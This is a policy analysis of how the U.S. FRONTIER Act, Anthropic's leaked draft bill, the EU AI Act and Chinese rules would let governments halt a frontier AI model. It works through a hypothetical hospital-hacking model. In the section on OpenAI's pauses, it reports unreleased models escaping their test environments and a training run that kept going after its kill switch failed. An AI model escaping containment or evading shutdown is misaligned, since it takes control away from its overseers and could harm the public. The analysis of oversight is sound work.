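But officials could get around the bill's limits. Its emergency order is supposed to be the only federal restriction based on catastrophic risk. In June, however, officials used export controls and cited national security, and they could do so again and say that catastrophic risk had nothing to do with it. To prevent this, Congress would have to bar officials from using export controls to block Americans from using a model that is on general sale, or require an export order with that effect to meet the same findings as an emergency order.

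The restraint would also slow the response to a real emergency. If the Fable 5 jailbreak had really made attacks on hospitals possible, three weeks of hearings before any action would have been far too long.

### Civilian testers, and China's filings

The choice of agency affects how much of the testing the public can see. OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI, in the Commerce Department, the main tester, whereas the executive order lets the NSA decide which models are covered. A civilian agency can publish its methods and let outside scientists criticise them, and Trahan argued similarly in August for civilian oversight. The NSA knows more about hacking, but its tests are secret. Under either plan, measuring what a model can do is separate from deciding whether it may be released. CAISI would become a licensing office only if a law made release depend on its findings.

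China has required something close to a licence since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A filing is a lighter procedure than a licence in Chinese law, but in practice officials test the service and the company waits for their approval before launching.

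The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services it has approved. It had approved 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The lists don't include refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often officials reject a service.

The system can handle so many services because much of the test is simple. A technical standard from February 2024 has companies build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of their model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it shouldn't. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values." A model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking into power stations. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, including those it uses only internally.

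A democracy shouldn't copy the political test, but the numbers weaken the claim that requiring approval before release must bring an industry to a halt. Speed depends mostly on what officials check. A hard test of hacking or biological ability takes weeks and needs scarce experts, so an American law could reserve it for the few models that do well on a quick screening test. For models that stay on the developer's servers, it would probably be enough to let the release go ahead after 30 days unless officials object, because the developer can still withdraw them. Developers should need explicit approval to publish the weights of a model that did well on the screening test, provided that officials have to answer by a fixed date and give their reasons.

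## When may a government stop a model?

Where no licence is needed, a developer may train, use and sell a model until officials order it to stop. Most developers would never receive such an order, so this power burdens the industry much less than licensing does. But officials have to act on the evidence they have at the time, against a company that probably knows the model much better than they do.

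### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore halt a training run, or stop a company's own researchers from using a model that nobody outside the company has seen. An order could also be narrower, such as one that cuts off a single group of users or lets the model run only while certain safeguards are on.

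The procedure has several stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and no technical assessment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
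3. **Final order.** The Secretary must make the full finding in writing, with facts and reasons. If Commerce has published test methods that bear on the question, it must apply them first. The order lasts 90 days.
4. **Renewal.** Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

A developer can get an earlier decision by asking for the hearing at once. If it asks on day 1, Commerce must decide by day 31, and the provisional order ends by day 38 unless a final order has replaced it. If it asks on day 10, the decision may not come until day 40.

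The hearing isn't independent, because the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the decision. A developer can't go to court until there is a final order, except to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal trial court in Washington could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge couldn't overturn it merely for disagreeing with the Secretary. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

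A short halt could therefore escape court review on ordinary grounds if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and never issued a final one. The Fable 5 suspension in June lasted 19 days, well within that period. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts. Congress would receive a copy of the first order within three days, but Commerce would not have to publish it.

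An order would also cover modified copies of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by retraining the model under another name. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. A developer with $60 billion in yearly sales takes in about $164 million a day, so it could afford that for a long time. Its executives would probably worry more about the prison sentence of up to 10 years for willful violations.

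One clause makes these orders the only way the federal government can restrict a model on such grounds. It names the President, makes any other such restriction unenforceable, and lets the developer sue. The clause clearly responds to the export order against Anthropic, but it has two gaps besides allowing restrictions on other grounds, such as national security. It doesn't cover an official who calls a risk serious but *not* imminent, and that official might have more freedom to act under some other law. It also protects only models above the bill's compute threshold, so the developer of a capable model below the threshold couldn't use it to fight an export order.

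### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and could not halt one itself. The court could suspend the model for 45 days at first. The draft was unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes 37 pages, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and with penalties and time limits in brackets or blank.

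The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The harm would have to be as large as in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. In June Anthropic had said the government should be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which is a looser test.

Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. His criticism of the wording is fair, but a court would have to look at the danger anyway to decide whether the risk met the threshold.

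Calvin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Commerce also couldn't set standards for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argued that a bill displacing state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim, however, thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and containment failures.

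Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then said in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, but also wanted to prevent abuse of a substantial power. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which came from California law.

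Cimino added that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) suggests that the bar may apply only to suspensions under the draft's own framework. If so, the draft would give Anthropic little protection from another order like the one in June.

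Mowshowitz thinks the comparison with workplaces is wrong because frontier AI could cause harm that nobody can undo. On this view, officials should take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. Mowshowitz also points out that American workplace law already goes some way towards this, since a court can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer. (Such an order lasts no more than five days.)

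Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts on state law, and Cimino said states should keep a role in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. Amodei's November essay gave principles for legislation but did not redraft these clauses. On 7 December, Amodei said the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Congressional staff therefore still had to guess how much proof Anthropic thinks a government should need to halt a model.

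### What the European Commission can already do

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model or restrict its availability on the market. Although Article 93 calls this a "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $60 billion in sales, the maximum equals 180 days of the FRONTIER Act's daily fine.

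Under Article 93, the Commission may restrict or withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate", without having to predict 50 deaths, and the article sets no time limit on a restriction. The Commission needs more evidence to require new safeguards: an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Read literally, the article makes it easier to withdraw a model than to order the developer to fix it. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect the Commission to have considered the fix first.

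The Commission can also negotiate with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. Otherwise, the provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission decides, except in urgent cases. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the restriction stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

Europe has broad power to stop a model that is on sale, but it is doubtful that this power extends to unreleased models. A company can't withdraw a product it has never released, and the AI Act's research exemption may mean that the Act doesn't apply to an unreleased model at all.

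### A model that can break into hospitals

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model in America and Europe on 1 April 2027. The model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the company's staff already use it. On 1 March an independent verifier concludes that the model can break into hospital networks without help, because it broke into six of ten realistic copies. The developer disagrees, saying that nobody was defending the copies and that the released version will refuse such requests.

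Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would first have to connect the break-ins to a catastrophe. An attack on one hospital might not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so the verifier would probably have to show that the model could attack many hospitals at once. If the verifier judged the risk imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary by 4 March.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 5 March that forbids release and internet access but lets staff keep testing the model offline. The developer asks for a hearing on 8 March, so Commerce must decide by 7 April. If Commerce upholds the order and issues a final order on 7 April, the final order will last until 6 July. The developer can then sue, 33 days after the halt began.

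Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce might file its petition on 5 March, but staff could keep using the model until a judge ruled. The petition could come much later, because the evaluator would have 72 hours to report from the end of its assessment. If the evaluator discovered the problem on 1 March, halfway through an assessment ending on 31 March, its report would be due on 3 April, two days after the release, though a responsible evaluator would report sooner.

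The judge would then have to choose between two sets of experts. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the verifier is right. Under the usual civil standard, Commerce would lose, because it would have to show that the verifier is more likely than not to be right. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same judge might well uphold the order, because a Secretary could reasonably have believed the verifier.

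In Europe, the AI Office might respond to the verifier's report by demanding documents and evaluating the model. But it is not clear that the Commission could act before 1 April. After the release it could act quickly if the matter was urgent, though by then the model might have millions of users.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington | European Commission |
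| Evidence needed | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | Proof of a foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size | Grounds for thinking a restriction necessary and appropriate |
| Who bears the burden | Commerce at the hearing; the developer in court | Commerce | Commission must give reasons; provider must sue to overturn them |
| Start of the halt in this case | 5 March | Whenever the judge rules | Probably after 1 April |
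| Length | 45 days, then 90 at a time | 45 days at first | No fixed limit |

These differences would matter far more if the developer planned to publish the model's weights on 1 April, because a halt that began on 2 April would not get them back.

### What OpenAI's pauses involved

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026, which gives a rough idea of what a halt involves. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. The pause was partial, as the title of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) indicates.

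On 20 September another agent reached the outside world during training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The training run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't. Staff were confused about whether to pause it, and it ran for two and a half hours before someone shut it down by hand. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described this as a failure of the kill switch.

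OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its newest generation of models. ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running. The company decided not to restart the training run that had gone wrong and said it might pause again. The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI described a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

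A legal order takes effect when the developer receives it, but the model keeps running until the company's staff and equipment can shut it down. If a model were attacking hospitals, two and a half hours would be a long time. A law that relies on emergency orders should therefore also make developers practise shutting their models down, so that any faults in the process are found before an emergency.

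Officials would also have to decide what should stop. OpenAI's September pause included evaluations, which makes sense if the testing environment is the danger. But a developer may need to test the model to prove that it has fixed the problem. If an emergency order stopped all internal use, the developer might be unable to meet the conditions for lifting it. The FRONTIER Act would allow an exception for secure testing, as in the hospital case, but wouldn't require one.

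These pauses probably make halting a model look easier than it would be under a government order. OpenAI agreed that something was wrong, chose what to stop and kept its main products on sale. A company that thought officials had made a mistake might comply slowly, or comply at once and then challenge the order in court.

### A needless halt or a late one

Suppose that keeping the hospital model off the market costs the developer and its future users $50 million a week, and that an attack would do $10 billion in harm. If a week's halt would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when

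p × $10 billion > $50 million

where *p* is the chance that the attack would otherwise happen because officials had waited that week. So *p* has to be above only 0.5%. For a model already on sale and worth $20 billion a year to its users, a week costs about $385 million, and *p* has to be almost 4%. Both figures are far below the 50% that a court might demand under the usual civil standard.

This is a good reason to make a first, short halt easy to obtain, especially for an unreleased model, but a weaker reason to make a long one easy. Every extra week adds to the harm the halt does, and testers should be learning more about the danger in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act fits this reasoning reasonably well by moving from a preliminary determination to a full written finding.

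But a government that could halt a model over a 0.5% risk could halt almost any frontier model, since hardly anyone can rule out a risk that small. It might use the power to punish a company that had criticised the President, or get what it wanted just by threatening to use it. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as written by a company that a capricious government had already targeted. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially abuse of threats, but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

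The risk of abuse is a better argument for reviewing a halt quickly in court than for delaying the halt. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately and require a court to review the order within, say, seven days. The judge could decide whether the evidence justified a short halt, and require much stronger evidence for a longer one. In the hospital case, this would stop the model on the same day as the FRONTIER Act would, but the developer would get its first independent hearing by 12 March instead of after 7 April. A week is very little time for a judge to understand a dispute about hacking tests, so the court would probably need its own technical experts.

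### Can anyone show that a risk is imminent?

Both American texts depend on the word "imminent". If it covers any risk that exists today, as the FRONTIER Act's definition might, the word adds almost nothing to the test. If the harm itself must be close, officials may have to wait until it is too late to prevent it.

Even after the July break-in at Hugging Face, officials would have struggled to find an imminent catastrophic risk, unless they treated the break-in as a warning of something much worse. Nobody died, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

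Rapid progress shortens the warning time. Less than five months after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, two of its successors could reliably break into a practice network that it had failed to breach in every attempt. Suppose a capability takes 120 days to go from barely detectable to reliable, and evaluators assess the model every 180 days, as Anthropic's draft would require. The chance that an assessment falls within those 120 days is 120/180, or two in three. In the remaining third of cases, evaluators would find no sign of the capability at one assessment and find it already reliable at the next. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could catch such a change between reports if they were looking in the right place.

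Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing so quickly that companies had to slow down and let risk prevention catch up. That argument doesn't fit well with a draft bill under which the government must wait for an imminent danger and then prove it in court. Cimino said this was because the essay's ideas were too new to turn into legal language. The November principles, as listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Officials could enforce such a limit without predicting when a catastrophe would happen.

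The laws that Cimino cited as models define imminence better than either American text does. Both compare the time until harm with the time that slower remedies would take. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical risk is imminent if the injury is likely to happen before an ordinary regulation could prevent it. Under workplace law, a danger is imminent if it could be expected to kill or seriously harm someone before the normal enforcement process could remove it.

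For AI, the important date is often the last one on which a halt would still work. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital computer systems, the first attack may be six months away, but officials can prevent it only before the release, so they should be able to call the risk imminent. If the same model has no release date and is kept on a well-guarded server without internet access, they probably have time to order more tests before deciding whether to stop it.
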